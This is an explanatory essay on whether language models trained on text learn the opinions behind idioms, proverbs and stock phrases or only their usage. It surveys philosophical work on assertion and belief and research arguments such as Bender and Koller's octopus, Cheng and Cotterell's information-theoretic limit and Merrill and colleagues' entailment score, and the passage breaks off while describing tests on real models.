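# Do language models trained on text acquire the beliefs behind common expressions, or only their usage?

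## Common expressions and the opinions behind them

Language models learn to continue text by training on very large collections of human writing, in which the same ready-made phrases appear again and again. A common expression is any widely used phrase or stock remark, such as an idiom, a proverb, a polite formula, a popular claim, or a typical thing to say about oneself. Many common expressions look like statements of opinion, and some are, but people also say many things they do not believe, and a trained model produces both kinds with equal ease.

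A model's correct use of a phrase doesn't show what the model has learned. It may have learned only when people say the phrase. It may also have learned that many people hold the view about the world or themselves that the phrase seems to express (a common opinion). Or it may have adopted that opinion itself. Philosophers discussed a version of this problem in human speakers long before language models existed, and most of the useful distinctions come from them.

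Five expressions show how much the cases differ.

"Bless you", said after a sneeze, is worded as a religious wish, but the speaker is performing a small courtesy. J. L. Austin, who founded the theory of speech acts, took greeting and congratulating as model cases of doing something with words rather than reporting something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Assertion* summarises his later classification, which groups congratulating with apologizing and cursing. Blessing fits easily in the same group. An atheist can say "bless you" sincerely because she only has to mean the courtesy.

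Someone who says "The sun rises at six" to a friend setting an alarm clock claims that the sun will appear over the horizon at six, without committing herself to the view that it travels round the Earth. The verb "rises" nevertheless fits that older theory better than the modern one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) gives "the sun going down" as an example of talk that people keep because it is convenient, whatever they believe about astronomy.

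"Opposites attract" and "birds of a feather flock together" contradict each other if read as general laws about couples and friends, yet the same person may use both in a week without noticing a conflict. *Computational Paremiology* (Davis, Danforth and colleagues, 2021), a study that counts proverbs in books, newspapers and tweets, offers some reasons for this. On the definitions it collects, a proverb is a statement of "apparent truth" that offers the wisdom of a culture "as opposed to that of the speaker", so people can use one without claiming any expertise. It also reports Michael Lieber's argument that proverbs are inherently ambiguous and that this ambiguity helps people make sense of confusing situations. A woman who says "opposites attract" of her quiet brother and his loud wife is committed to something about that couple but not necessarily to the general law, and she may never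 have asked herself whether she believes it.

"Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" is the simplest of the five expressions. A parent who tells a child this usually means that it is true, and is wrong if it is false.

"Typical, I always get it wrong" is the hardest expression to interpret. Listeners take "always" as an exaggeration, but the speaker does commit himself to having just made a mistake and being annoyed about it. He may also have a settled low opinion of his own competence, or he may only be saying what people around him say when they miss a turning. The wording is the same in both cases.

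### Asserting, presupposing and signalling

The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed to sentences such as "It is raining but I don't believe that it is raining", which could be true but which nobody can sensibly assert. He explained that a speaker implies that she believes what she asserts, and this speaker then says that she does not. This gives a rough test of whether using a common expression implies a belief. "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, but I don't believe it does" makes no sense as an assertion. "The sun rises at six, but I don't believe that the sun moves" does make sense, and so does "bless you, though I don't believe in blessings", though it is tactless. For proverbs, the result depends on delivery, since a speaker who adds "as they say" can easily deny believing the general rule that the proverb states.

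Speakers also presuppose things, which means they take them for granted without asserting them. The standard test for a presupposition is whether the sentence still implies it when negated. "Martha regrets drinking John's home brew" and "Martha doesn't regret drinking John's home brew" both imply that Martha drank it. Similarly, "that's typical of me" and "that isn't typical of me" both imply that the speaker is commenting on something that has just happened. Text often conveys opinions this way. When a columnist asks why opposites attract, a reader comes away with the opinion that they do, even though the columnist hasn't asserted it.

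Speakers also signal things, intentionally or not, that they neither claim nor presuppose, such as politeness, a mood or an allegiance. Saying "bless you", for example, signals good manners. "Enough is enough" asserts almost nothing, yet people use it to signal an opinion. Davis and colleagues found that it was the most popular proverb on Twitter from 2016 onwards. They tentatively trace its rise to Senator Bernie Sanders, who used it against the political status quo. It later became a cry of protest over mass shootings and police killings. The phrase dates from the sixteenth century, and its wording stayed the same while the opinion people used it to signal changed.

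The philosopher Paul Grice distinguished what a sentence means in general from what a speaker means by it on one occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Paul Grice* (2005) illustrates speaker meaning with a wordless example, in which an oncoming driver flashes her headlights at night. She intends you to believe that your lights are off, to recognise that intention, and to hold the belief partly because you recognise it. With idioms, the two kinds of meaning differ. "Break a leg" is a good-luck greeting, as *It's not Rocket Science* (Chakrabarty, Choi and Shwartz, 2021) notes, and nobody who says it before a performance wishes for an injury.

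Grice also noticed that speakers can imply something and then take it back. If a driver says she is low on petrol and her passenger answers that there is a station round the corner, he implies that it is open. He can take back that implication without contradicting himself by adding "but I don't know whether it is open", whereas he would contradict himself if he took back his assertion that there is a station.

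One change in Grice's theory matters especially for language models. In 1957 he held that a person who states something intends the hearer to believe it. By 1968 he held that the speaker intends the hearer to think that the speaker believes it, often hoping the hearer will come to agree. On the later account, a listener first learns from an ordinary statement what the speaker believes, and adopting that belief is an extra step.

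### Beliefs that people repeat but seldom use

People who sincerely assert the same opinion may hold it in different ways. In *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs*, the anthropologist Dan Sperber (1997) distinguishes intuitive beliefs from reflective ones. Intuitive beliefs are stored in a kind of mental database, and a person uses them freely as premises, in reasoning and in action, without thinking about where they came from. A reflective belief is embedded in another belief that supports it, such as that a trusted teacher said so, that there is a proof, or, in one of Sperber's examples, that "everybody knows" real truffles are expensive. The person will assert a reflective belief and agree when others assert it, but the embedding keeps it separate from the rest of what she knows.

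His clearest cases are beliefs that people only half understand. A boy called Bob hears at Sunday school that the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost are one. He trusts his teacher, so he believes it and will say so, though he has only the vaguest idea what it would mean for it to be true. A girl called Lisa, who had thought "Sun" was the name of one object, hears from her science teacher that there are millions of suns. She draws some conclusions from this, such as that there are many suns, so people can reason from a reflective belief, though not freely.

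Beliefs also move from one kind of storage to the other. You learn from a railway employee that the last Sunday train leaves at 11:45, and months later you remember the time but not the employee.

People can hold the knuckle claim in either way. A man who heard it from his grandmother might repeat it to his children yet crack his own knuckles every morning without worry, while his sister holds it as plain fact and winces at the sound. Both would give the same answer if asked about it. Sperber's argument is strongest for half-understood ideas, which a person cannot store as plain fact because she lacks the concepts. He suggests more than he proves that people also hold claims they fully understand without storing them as plain fact. In *Believing Maurice Bloch on doubting, doubting him on believing*, published by Cognition and Culture, he concedes that he has not persuaded Bloch, a friend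 and long-standing opponent in the argument, that there are two kinds of belief.

The same mechanism handles opinions that a person does not share. In Sperber's example, Mary knows that Peter believes the Earth is flat, that John said it is flat, and that the hypothesis is absurd. All three thoughts contain the proposition that the Earth is flat, but Mary does not believe it. She can still reason with it by temporarily assuming it is true, inferring that the Earth is not spherical, and attributing that conclusion to Peter.

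### How a language model learns from text

A model starts with none of this and gets only the writing. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, software cuts the text into short pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then looks up the token that did come next and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly, so that this token would have been more probable. It repeats this over an enormous corpus. In symbols, the procedure tries to make the following quantity small:

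loss = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model gives it based on the preceding tokens. The log-likelihood of a text is the logarithm of the probability the model gives that text. Suppose a story reads "He sneezed, and she said, 'Bless" and the model gives the next token, "you", a probability of 0.5. That token adds 0.69 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the token adds 0.11.

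If a bishop and an atheist each wrote that same story, word for word, the procedure would compute the same loss and make the same adjustment, because the formula contains only text and has no term for what either writer had in mind. Any difference between the two can affect the model only through their other writing, such as a sermon by the bishop or perhaps a polemic by the atheist. The number of times a phrase occurs also doesn't measure how many people hold an opinion. "Easier said than done", the most frequent proverb in one survey that Davis and colleagues cite, occurred 62 times in a corpus of 100 million words.

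Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as questions with good answers. Developers often use the same loss as in the original training. They may also reward the model for answers that human judges prefer, but this method also scores the model's written answers, and no stage of training directly examines what a speaker believes.

This establishes what the target is, but there is disagreement about what a model has to learn to meet it.

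### Usage, attribution and endorsement

A model might learn three things from the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The first is its usage, meaning when people say it, who says it, and which words tend to appear around it. A model that has learned the usage completes "Stop cracking your knuckles, you'll get" with "arthritis", and in a story it is more likely to give the line to a parent than to a rheumatologist.

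A model might also learn to attribute the opinion, that is, to represent that some person or group holds it. Such a model answers "arthritis" when asked what many people think knuckle-cracking causes. If a character in a story believes the claim, the model can infer that she will worry when her son cracks his knuckles, much as Mary reasons on Peter's behalf.

Endorsing an opinion means treating it as true in one's own answers, inferences and decisions. A model that endorses the claim that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis would tell a patient to stop doing it. If someone asked about their chances of arthritis and mentioned the habit only in passing, the model would also count it as a risk factor.

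People can have any of these without the others. A rheumatologist who rejects the claim still knows how people use it and who believes it. Someone who grew up speaking another language may hold the opinion firmly without ever having come across the English sentence. An expression can also stay in use with no opinion behind it, a possibility that Davis and colleagues mention. For example, people talk of a "silver lining" without knowing the proverb about clouds that it came from.

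A person can endorse a view in some ways and not in others. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes people who sincerely assert that all races are intellectually equal but are disposed to act as if their own were superior. His paper *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* treats these as "in-between" cases, where it is not quite right to say either that the person has the belief or that she lacks it. If people can endorse a view partially, there is no reason to expect a model's endorsement to be all or nothing.

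### Belief in a functional sense

For this question, a belief is a state that makes a system treat a claim as true across many tasks, including tasks that never mention the claim. Saying that a model has a belief in this functional sense does not imply that it has an inner life.

The idea comes from functionalism, the view that a mental state's typical causes and effects make it the kind of state it is. Similarly, a hard drive is a hard drive because of what it does for a computer, whether it contains magnetic tape or lasers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four relations that philosophers often treat as typical of belief. People come to believe what plainly follows from their other beliefs. They come to believe what they perceive in good conditions. When they want a result and believe some action would bring it about, they tend to form an intention to act. And they tend to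 assert what they believe when conditions favour sincerity.

A belief can affect what someone perceives, infers, chooses and says. Fluent use of a phrase is weak evidence of the belief behind it because it involves only the last of these. Perception is hard to apply as a test to a model trained only on text. Inference and choice are easier to apply, and formal criteria for belief in models rely on them.

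Some philosophers would say this definition misses something essential. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2000) includes dispositions to have certain experiences alongside dispositions to act and reason. Others go further and identify belief with a disposition to feel conviction. On such views, a system could pass every functional test and still not believe anything in the full sense. The functional definition leaves open whether these views are right. It also leaves open whether a believer must store an inner sentence or map that matches the claim, or whether the right pattern of behaviour is enough.

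## The view that models learn only usage

On one view, a model trained on text learns how people use expressions, but not the opinions behind them or who holds those opinions. A model that supplies "bless you" after a sneeze has learned where the phrase goes. On this view, the same is true of correct answers. If the question of whether knuckle-cracking causes arthritis is followed on most pages by the answer that it doesn't, a model that answers "no" may have learned only where that answer goes.

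### The octopus on the telegraph cable

The computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) gave the best-known argument for this view in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They start by defining form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as the relation between forms and communicative intents, which are people's purposes in speaking, such as passing on information, getting something done or just being sociable. In their account, understanding an expression means working back from the form to the intent.

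The second premise is that intents concern things outside language. A person who says "Open the window!" has in mind a window in the room she shares with her listener. The third is that a language model, which Bender and Koller define as any system trained only to predict strings, receives only forms. Its training data never pairs a form with an intent, so they conclude that it cannot learn how the two are related. More text doesn't help, because it is more data of the same kind. They accept that a model learns a useful "reflection" of meaning, such as which words resemble each other.

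Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies accurately. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. While A only chats about her day, the octopus may fool her. Then she describes a coconut catapult she has invented. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or rope are, but B often answered similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A finds the reply meaningful because she assumes that anyone who writes English sentences means something by them. Finally, a bear chases A. She asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus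 has no useful reply.

The catapult episode bears most directly on common expressions. The octopus correctly uses one of them, "Cool idea, great job!", without having an opinion of the catapult or knowing what B would have thought of it. Bender and Koller grant that small talk in general works this way, because its purpose is mainly social and it hardly depends on the facts of anyone's situation. "Bless you" is a similar remark, so a model could use it perfectly for years without showing whether it had learned anything beyond usage.

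The bear example has held up less well. When Bender and Koller tried A's plea on GPT-2, a 2019 model, it generated the reply, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots can produce sensible advice about bears and sticks. Bender and Koller had argued that people constantly form new intents, so a system without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. Models evidently generalise to new messages without doing that. It remains open whether they do so by learning meaning or richer patterns of form, and on Bender and Koller's definition, even excellent replies could not settle the question.

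Two papers object to the definition itself. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that if understanding a form requires linking it to an intent, a system that handles only forms fails by definition, so the octopus thought experiment adds nothing to the argument. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) argues that "understanding" covers more than one ability. Text is plainly enough for structural knowledge, meaning knowledge of how things relate to each other, but plainly not enough for acting in the world, which also takes motor skills. The same paper also objects that an octopus lonely enough to join a conversation must already have some concept of communication.

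A more recent reply draws on measurements of embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use to represent words and images. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) surveys evidence that embeddings learned from text alone and embeddings learned from images alone have such similar structure that a simple linear transformation brings them close together. If so, patterns in text already carry some information about how things look, and the octopus could learn a good deal about coconuts. It would still need some way to tell which of its patterns corresponded to which object. That gap matters for building a catapult, but much less for learning about opinions. A model can learn that people who say "opposites attract" are usually talking about couples without seeing any images, and images would probably add little on whether those people believe it.

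### Which words come next

Shanahan (2024), in *Talking about large language models*, argues that a user who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are most likely to come next, given the statistics of a vast body of English text, rather than who walked on the Moon. The model answers "Neil Armstrong" in the same way that it continues "Twinkle, twinkle" with "little star", or completes a sentence about where Frodo Baggins returned after the ring was destroyed with "the Shire". On this account, the model performs the same operation in all three cases, although a reader sees a historical fact, a line of verse and an event in a novel.

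Shanahan therefore distinguishes knowing that "Burundi" is likely to come after "The country to the south of Rwanda is" from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. A person who answers "Burundi" can look at a map, consult a book or argue the point with a friend, and can change their mind as a result. Shanahan thinks nothing counts as a belief about the shared world unless its holder can update it on evidence from that world. The trained model on its own lacks this ability, and so does a simple chatbot built around it. He accepts that a model "encodes" knowledge, as an encyclopedia does.

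In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he rejects a common reading of his view, that models are nothing but word predictors and so can never have beliefs. He is asking when the word "belief" fits without caveats, and he says its original use is to describe creatures that go and find things out. A simple chatbot can't walk across the room to see whether a pot is full of water. The word fits better as developers add vision, then tools such as web search, then a robot's body.

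Shanahan therefore requires more for belief than the functional definition does. A system could meet the functional definition without being able to check the claim. So could a person who warns his children about knuckle-cracking and avoids it himself, but never looks the matter up. Shanahan's argument gives a good reason to doubt that a bare model tracks the truth, but leaves open whether the model relies on some claims consistently.

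His description of the task also reveals little about how a model carries it out. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) compare two imaginary models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. Both predict the next word, so next-word prediction can't explain why the baseball model does badly on questions about whisking eggs. The explanation has to describe what each model has learned about its subject. They add that anyone who reduces a model to word prediction should also be ready to call it a mere number cruncher, since all its operations are arithmetic. *Large Language Models* (2023) similarly argues that training on a simple objective can leave a model with complex representations of language.

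These replies show that a model can't be assumed to have learned only which words go together just because it predicts words. They don't show that a model has learned opinions, and Grzankowski and colleagues expressly set aside whether models are sensitive to meaning at all. A separate argument, which rests partly on a result about entailment, concerns whether accurate prediction forces a model to represent what speakers think.

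### A corpus that contradicts itself

In *The philosophical misconception behind the LLM cult*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette disputes the common assumption that a model trained on a large corpus knows whatever knowledge is in it. The assumption would make sense if the corpus were consistent, but it contains both the claim that the Earth is round and the claim that it is flat. The model will produce either claim depending on the prompt, sometimes both in a single conversation, and with apparent confidence each time. Brette says that merging two confident assertions produces a confident contradiction rather than doubt.

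Brette thinks the proposal to train only on good sources, such as academic textbooks, rests on a naive picture of science as a growing stock of certified truths. Historians and philosophers of science such as Thomas Kuhn have shown that new theories contradict the ones they replace, and that rival theories coexist. Scientists try to resolve these contradictions, but a statistical model of their writings reproduces them. Brette concludes that neither more text nor larger models can solve the problem.

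Proverbs fit his description well. Text contains "opposites attract" and "birds of a feather flock together", and a model that has learned both will supply whichever suits the couple in the story, as people do. Its choice reflects the situations in which people say each proverb, as the usage view predicts.

The argument is weaker for the shape of the Earth. Geography textbooks describe it as round and posts on flat-Earth forums mostly describe it as flat, so keeping track of the kind of writer helps a model predict both kinds of text. A model that had learned who says what would be expected to change its answers with the prompt, which some writers describe as a kind of role play. Brette shows that a corpus is not itself a body of knowledge, but a reader can still get knowledge from contradictory sources by working out who is reliable, as historians do. Brette's argument doesn't rule out that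 training produces something similar, but it does show that fitting the text doesn't directly reward a model for settling on one answer.

### A limit on recovering what a speaker meant

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, make the sharpest recent case for this view. They describe communication with three quantities: M is the meaning a speaker intends, U is the words she utters, and C is the context, which covers everything else she and her listener share, such as who they are, where they are and what they have already said to each other. A listener who has both U and C usually gets M right. Cheng and Cotterell ask how well anyone could infer M from U alone.

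They measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. H(M | U) is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains, on average, for someone who knows the words. It splits into two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

H(M | U, C) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows both the words and the context. I(M; C | U) is the uncertainty that the context removes for someone who already knows the words. Cheng and Cotterell assume that H(M | U, C) is generally small, because people mostly understand each other. If so, the context would resolve most of the uncertainty that the words alone leave.

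A standard theorem called Fano's inequality turns this uncertainty into a limit on accuracy. Suppose there are k possible meanings, with k at least three, and let p be the probability of picking the right one from the words alone. Then

p ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(p)] / log₂(k − 1)

Here H₂(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the guess is right. Since p appears on both sides of the inequality, the limit is the largest p that satisfies it. This limit holds for every method, including a bigger model or one with unlimited training text, because nothing computed from the words can carry more information about the meaning than the words do.

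The theorem holds whatever M stands for. As an invented example, let M be the attitude behind "bless you", and suppose there are only three: courtesy, a sincere religious wish and sarcasm. Suppose also that the words alone leave 1.2 bits of uncertainty about the attitude. With three options, log₂(k − 1) is 1, so the inequality becomes p ≤ 1 − 1.2 + H₂(p), and the largest solution is about 0.69. Someone who sees only the words can therefore identify the attitude at most about 69% of the time. A reader can reach this limit by always guessing courtesy if 69% of speakers mean courtesy, 15.5% mean the religious wish and 15.5% are sarcastic, a mix with almost exactly 1.2 bits of uncertainty. If tone of voice and knowledge of the speaker cut the uncertainty to 0.1 bits, the limit would rise to about 99%.

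#### The three experiments

Cheng and Cotterell first tested the limit on artificial languages, where they could set the uncertainty exactly. In one set of six languages, speakers had ten possible meanings, ten contexts and fifteen symbols. Ten of the symbols each had one fixed meaning. The meaning of the other five depended on the context, so that symbol 11 meant 3 in context 2 and something else in every other context. The languages differed in how often speakers used these five symbols. Cheng and Cotterell trained a small neural network on 10,000 examples from each language to guess meanings from symbols alone, and its best accuracy stayed below the limit every time. They got the same result with eight more languages, whose meanings were points in a square rather than separate categories.

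The second experiment used Mandarin, in which speakers often drop a pronoun that the listener can work out. After dinner, a speaker can ask a friend the equivalent of "have chewing gum?" and the friend understands "you". Cheng and Cotterell took 904,996 short lines from a collection of television subtitles, each with one pronoun, stated or dropped. Speakers had dropped it in 20.3% of the lines. The researchers fed a sample of 50,000 lines to six models, three trained on text and three on text and images, and trained a classifier to recover the pronoun from each model's internal activations. The calculated limit on the score was about 0.93 or 0.94. A crude rule that reads off the pronoun if it is stated and otherwise guesses "I" scored 0.85, and no model did much better.

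Most of that 0.85 comes from lines that state the pronoun. By simple arithmetic, the rule gets only about a quarter of the dropped pronouns right, so the models must have gained little from the rest of the sentence. That supports the claim that bare words leave much unsaid. The match with the theorem is less impressive, because Cheng and Cotterell count only thirteen possible forms in this task, one for each of twelve pronouns and one for a missing pronoun. A limit calculated from those forms leaves out any clues in the other words, so a better model that receives the whole sentence might exceed 0.94 without contradicting the theorem.

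In their third experiment, Cheng and Cotterell used 38,975 rounds of a game in which a speaker and a listener both see three colour chips and the speaker describes one of them, for example as "Darkish red". They kept only rounds in which the listener picked the right chip. The classifiers had to recover the colour from the description alone, without seeing the other two chips, and an answer counted as right if it fell within 0.2 of the true colour on axes scaled from 0 to 1. All six models scored below the limit of 0.70. "Darkish red" is enough to pick out a chip when the other two are blue, but on its own it could describe many colours. There were too few repeated descriptions to measure this uncertainty directly, so they estimated it with a classifier built on the models' own features, which may put the limit somewhat too low.

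An older proof supports a similar conclusion. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), Merrill and colleagues showed that for some languages even a perfect learner with unlimited text can't work out whether two expressions refer to the same thing. Cheng and Cotterell note that this result concerns what expressions denote and requires exact answers, while their own concerns what speakers intend and allows for degrees of success.

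### What the limit leaves open

The limit applies to people as well. Someone who finds a slip of paper with "bless you" on it can't tell whether the writer was devout. The result therefore shows that words without their context are poor evidence of what a speaker meant, not that models process words worse than people do. The usage view also depends on the claim that a model never gets the context.

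In Cheng and Cotterell's definition, though, context includes the earlier conversation, and a language model normally receives a lot of surrounding text. If T is that text, the relevant uncertainty is H(M | U, T), which can't be greater than H(M | U) and is often much smaller. A novelist who writes that the vicar closed his eyes and said "bless you" has told the reader most of what a listener in the room would have known. Writing that a tired clerk said it for the ninth time that morning also narrows the possible meanings. The Mandarin models received each subtitle without the scene or the previous line. Cheng and Cotterell suggest adding context in future work. They also suggest that when models trained only on text infer implied meanings well, the wording itself may carry a lot of the information. Some context is never written down, which still limits what a model can infer, but nobody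 has measured that limit for ordinary documents.

The limit also applies to judgments about individual speakers. In the invented example, a system could know exactly what percentage of speakers hold each of the three attitudes behind "bless you" and still misjudge 31% of individual speakers. Learning a common opinion requires knowing how common each attitude is. There is reason to think text supplies this knowledge, since people write etiquette columns, surveys, sermons and complaints about what others mean by their stock phrases. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) argues that next-word prediction recovers the concepts people use to simplify the world, so that models imitate the human picture of the world rather than the world itself. If that is right, text is a better source on what people think than on what is true. However, the paper's mathematics concerns concepts, and two people can share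 the concepts of knuckle and arthritis while disagreeing about whether cracking knuckles causes arthritis.

### Training on more than text

These arguments assume a model trained only on text, but few deployed models are. Developers fine-tune them with human ratings, and many also train them on images. Bender and Koller said in 2020 that their argument doesn't apply to systems trained on data that goes beyond form, such as reading tests labeled with how one sentence relates to another. They said a model given such data might learn some aspects of meaning. Cheng and Cotterell describe human ratings as a signal about successful communication that raw text lacks. Their theorem still applies to a model trained on such ratings if the model has to work from a single utterance.

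Grzankowski and colleagues argue that the extra training changes what a model is. They compare such a model to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its makers started to redesign it for play. WD-40 is still a water displacer, though people use it as a lubricant, because nobody has reworked it for that purpose. Developers have optimised the model to answer questions and give advice, so in their view "word predictor" no longer describes it fully.

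Tools give language models another source of information. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) cites GeneGPT, a system that let a language model query public genetics databases. GeneGPT scored 0.83 on a set of genetics questions, compared with 0.00 to 0.44 for models without such tools. A system like this can check some of its answers, which is part of what Shanahan requires for belief. We can learn little from this result about opinions the model picked up from text, because the better answers came from the databases.

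Shanahan thinks fine-tuning on human ratings changes less than it seems to. He imagines a politician called Boris Frump, whom half the public adores and the other half despises. Before fine-tuning, a model asked to complete "Boris Frump is a" might produce high praise or a crude insult. After fine-tuning by raters who prefer neutrality, it produces "well-known politician". On Shanahan's account, the model is now answering a slightly different question about words, namely which likely continuation the raters would approve of, and has still not given an opinion of Frump. The same doubt applies when a fine-tuned model denies the knuckle claim, because raters who know the facts will approve of the true answer. To find out whether the model holds the belief or only produces what raters approve of, one would have to test it on tasks where no rater was marking that claim.

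## The view that predicting speech requires learning what speakers think

Some linguists and computer scientists argue that a model would have to pick up something about what people think to predict their words accurately, because people choose their words partly according to what they take to be true. Defenders of the usage view also start from the fact that a model learns by predicting text, but they draw the opposite conclusion.

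A mother who believes that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis may tell her son to stop cracking his, mention the habit to her doctor when her own fingers ache, and later warn her grandchildren. A mother who doesn't believe it is less likely to say these things. The belief therefore changes the probability of many sentences, including some that don't mention arthritis.

What a speaker has just said also affects what she is likely to say next. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, give the example of someone who says "I have two cats." She is unlikely to continue with "I don't have a cat", which contradicts her, or "I have a cat", which adds nothing new. "One is orange" is more natural because it is consistent with what she said and adds to it. All three continuations are short, grammatical and on the same subject, so a good predictor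 also has to track what follows from what, and training rewards a model for doing so. The linguist Zellig Harris had already proposed in 1954 that data on which sentences occur together could support a theory of meaning.

Meaning helps with prediction, at least across whole passages. By the classic estimate, English text carries about 1 bit of uncertainty per character, compared with about 5 bits for random characters. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) divides a text into a tree, with its main point at the top and the passages that develop it below, and reports that this structure contributes significantly to how predictable the text is. But a text's structure is different from its writer's opinions, and a writer with surprising views can still organise an essay predictably.

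### Speakers who try to be informative

Stating the argument mathematically requires a model of how people decide what to say, and such models usually start from Grice. In theories based on his work, speakers and listeners regard each other as rational agents who share the goal of exchanging information (Bergen, Levy and Goodman, 2014). *Conversational Implicatures* (2025) adds that the rules both sides take for granted let a speaker convey her meaning in fewer words than a fully literal statement needs.

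Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, give each speaker a belief state w, which is a full description of the facts as she takes them to be. The probability that she produces a text z is p(z | w). A language model never receives w. It receives only texts by many different speakers, so its target is an average:

p(z) = average of p(z | w) over all belief states w, weighted by how common each one is

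Their example is "We swung our swords. That was ever so long ago." This text is much more likely to come from the legendary Viking Ragnar Loðbrók than from a Reddit user reviewing a coffee maker, but the belief states of both speakers contribute to the average.

They begin with an artificially simple speaker, who picks at random from the sentences she believes. One sentence, x, entails another, y, if y is true in every possible situation in which x is true. Anyone who can sincerely say "I have two cats" can also sincerely say "I have a cat", so after x this speaker is exactly as likely to say y as to repeat x. If x doesn't entail y, some people who believe x don't believe y and won't say it, so y is less likely to follow x than a repeat of x is. Comparing these two probabilities therefore shows whether x entails y. This works even if the speakers are wrong, as long as they are sincere, so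 a corpus of sincere but false warnings about cracking knuckles would work as well as a corpus of facts.

Real people don't choose true sentences at random. Merrill and colleagues therefore define a "Gricean speaker", who weighs information against effort:

p(z | w) ∝ exp(α · I(z; w) − c(z))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". I(z; w) is the information the text gives a listener about w. It equals the logarithm of the probability the listener assigns to w after reading the text, minus the logarithm of the probability they assigned before. The penalty c(z) could be the length of the text, and α sets how heavily the speaker weighs information. The theory also assumes that the listener absorbs everything, so a sentence that already follows from earlier ones conveys no information.

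### The entailment score

For Gricean speakers, Merrill and colleagues derive a test of entailment that uses only the probabilities of texts:

E(x, y) = log p(xy) − log p(x$) − log p(yy) + log p(y$)

The symbol $ marks the end of a text, so p(x$) is the probability of a text containing only x, and p(xy) is the probability of a text that begins with x followed by y. A score near zero means that x entails y.

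To see why, consider a speaker who has just said x and can either add y or stop. Stopping conveys nothing. If x entails y, adding y conveys nothing either, so the two options differ only in cost:

log p(xy) − log p(x$) = c($) − c(y)

A speaker who has just said y and says it again also conveys nothing, whatever y is:

log p(yy) − log p(y$) = c($) − c(y)

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves zero. The odd-looking text yy is there only to measure the cost of y from text.

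Some invented figures show the score at work. Suppose that in a large corpus 1,000 texts consist only of "I have two cats" and 20 open with "I have two cats. I have a cat." Another 4,000 consist only of "I have a cat" and 80 open by saying it twice. The size of the corpus cancels out, so the probabilities can stay as counts:

E = log(20 / 1,000) − log(80 / 4,000) = log 0.02 − log 0.02 = 0

Now let y be "I have a dog". Suppose 300 texts open with "I have two cats. I have a dog", 5,000 consist only of "I have a dog", and 100 open with "I have a dog. I have a dog". The score is log 0.3 − log 0.02, or about 2.7 with natural logarithms. Having two cats doesn't entail having a dog, and people who have both animals have a reason to mention the dog.

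An outright contradiction scores far below zero, because almost nobody says "I have two cats. I don't have a cat." Some pairs that fall between the dog example and the contradiction score zero by accident. Few cat owners could truthfully add "I am badly allergic to cats", but those few have good reason to mention it, and the two effects might cancel out. Because of this problem, Merrill and colleagues later published a correction saying that a score of zero means either that x entails y or that the two sentences nearly contradict each other.

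### From an ideal model to a trained one

The proof concerns an ideal model that has learned the true probability of every text. Estimating those probabilities by counting would take an impractical amount of text. Merrill and colleagues calculate that the test would need about ten billion training sentences to work on four-word sentences, which is roughly the size of the training data for GPT-3, a 2020 model. Ten-word sentences would need about ten million times as many. A language model also generalises to sentences outside its training data. But people hardly ever repeat a sentence word for word, so ordinary training does little to make a model's estimate of p(yy) accurate.

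The score worked in a simulation. The researchers invented a tiny language with three possible states of the world and had an artificial Gricean speaker write up to ten million texts in it. Across about 1.1 million pairs of texts, the scores were much closer to zero on average when one text entailed the other. Scores from a simple model that predicts each item from the previous two worked better than scores from raw counts of whole texts. The researchers had programmed the speaker to fit their theory, so the simulation shows that the method works under its assumptions, but not that people meet those assumptions.

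Merrill and colleagues' most general theorem applies even if speakers aren't Gricean. It assumes only that whenever two languages differ in which sentences entail which, at least one text is more probable in one language than in the other. If so, the probabilities of texts contain enough information to recover the entailments. The assumption is hard to dispute, because meaning plainly affects what people say. But the proof gives no method for recovering entailments, and Merrill and colleagues can't guarantee that any computer could carry one out. The theorem is therefore much stronger evidence that text contains the information than that a trained model finds it.

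### The score on real models

In 2024, Merrill and colleagues tested the score on twelve language models from six families: GPT-2, OPT, Llama-1, Vicuna, Llama-2 and Llama-2-Chat. The models had 117 million to 70 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The researchers used each model to compute the four probabilities for pairs of sentences already labeled for whether the first entailed the second. Four large collections of pairs, RTE, MNLI, WaNLI and ANLI, came from crowd workers and covered many kinds of entailment. The researchers generated five smaller sets from templates, each covering one kind, such as the step from "All of the crops failed" to "Some of the crops failed".

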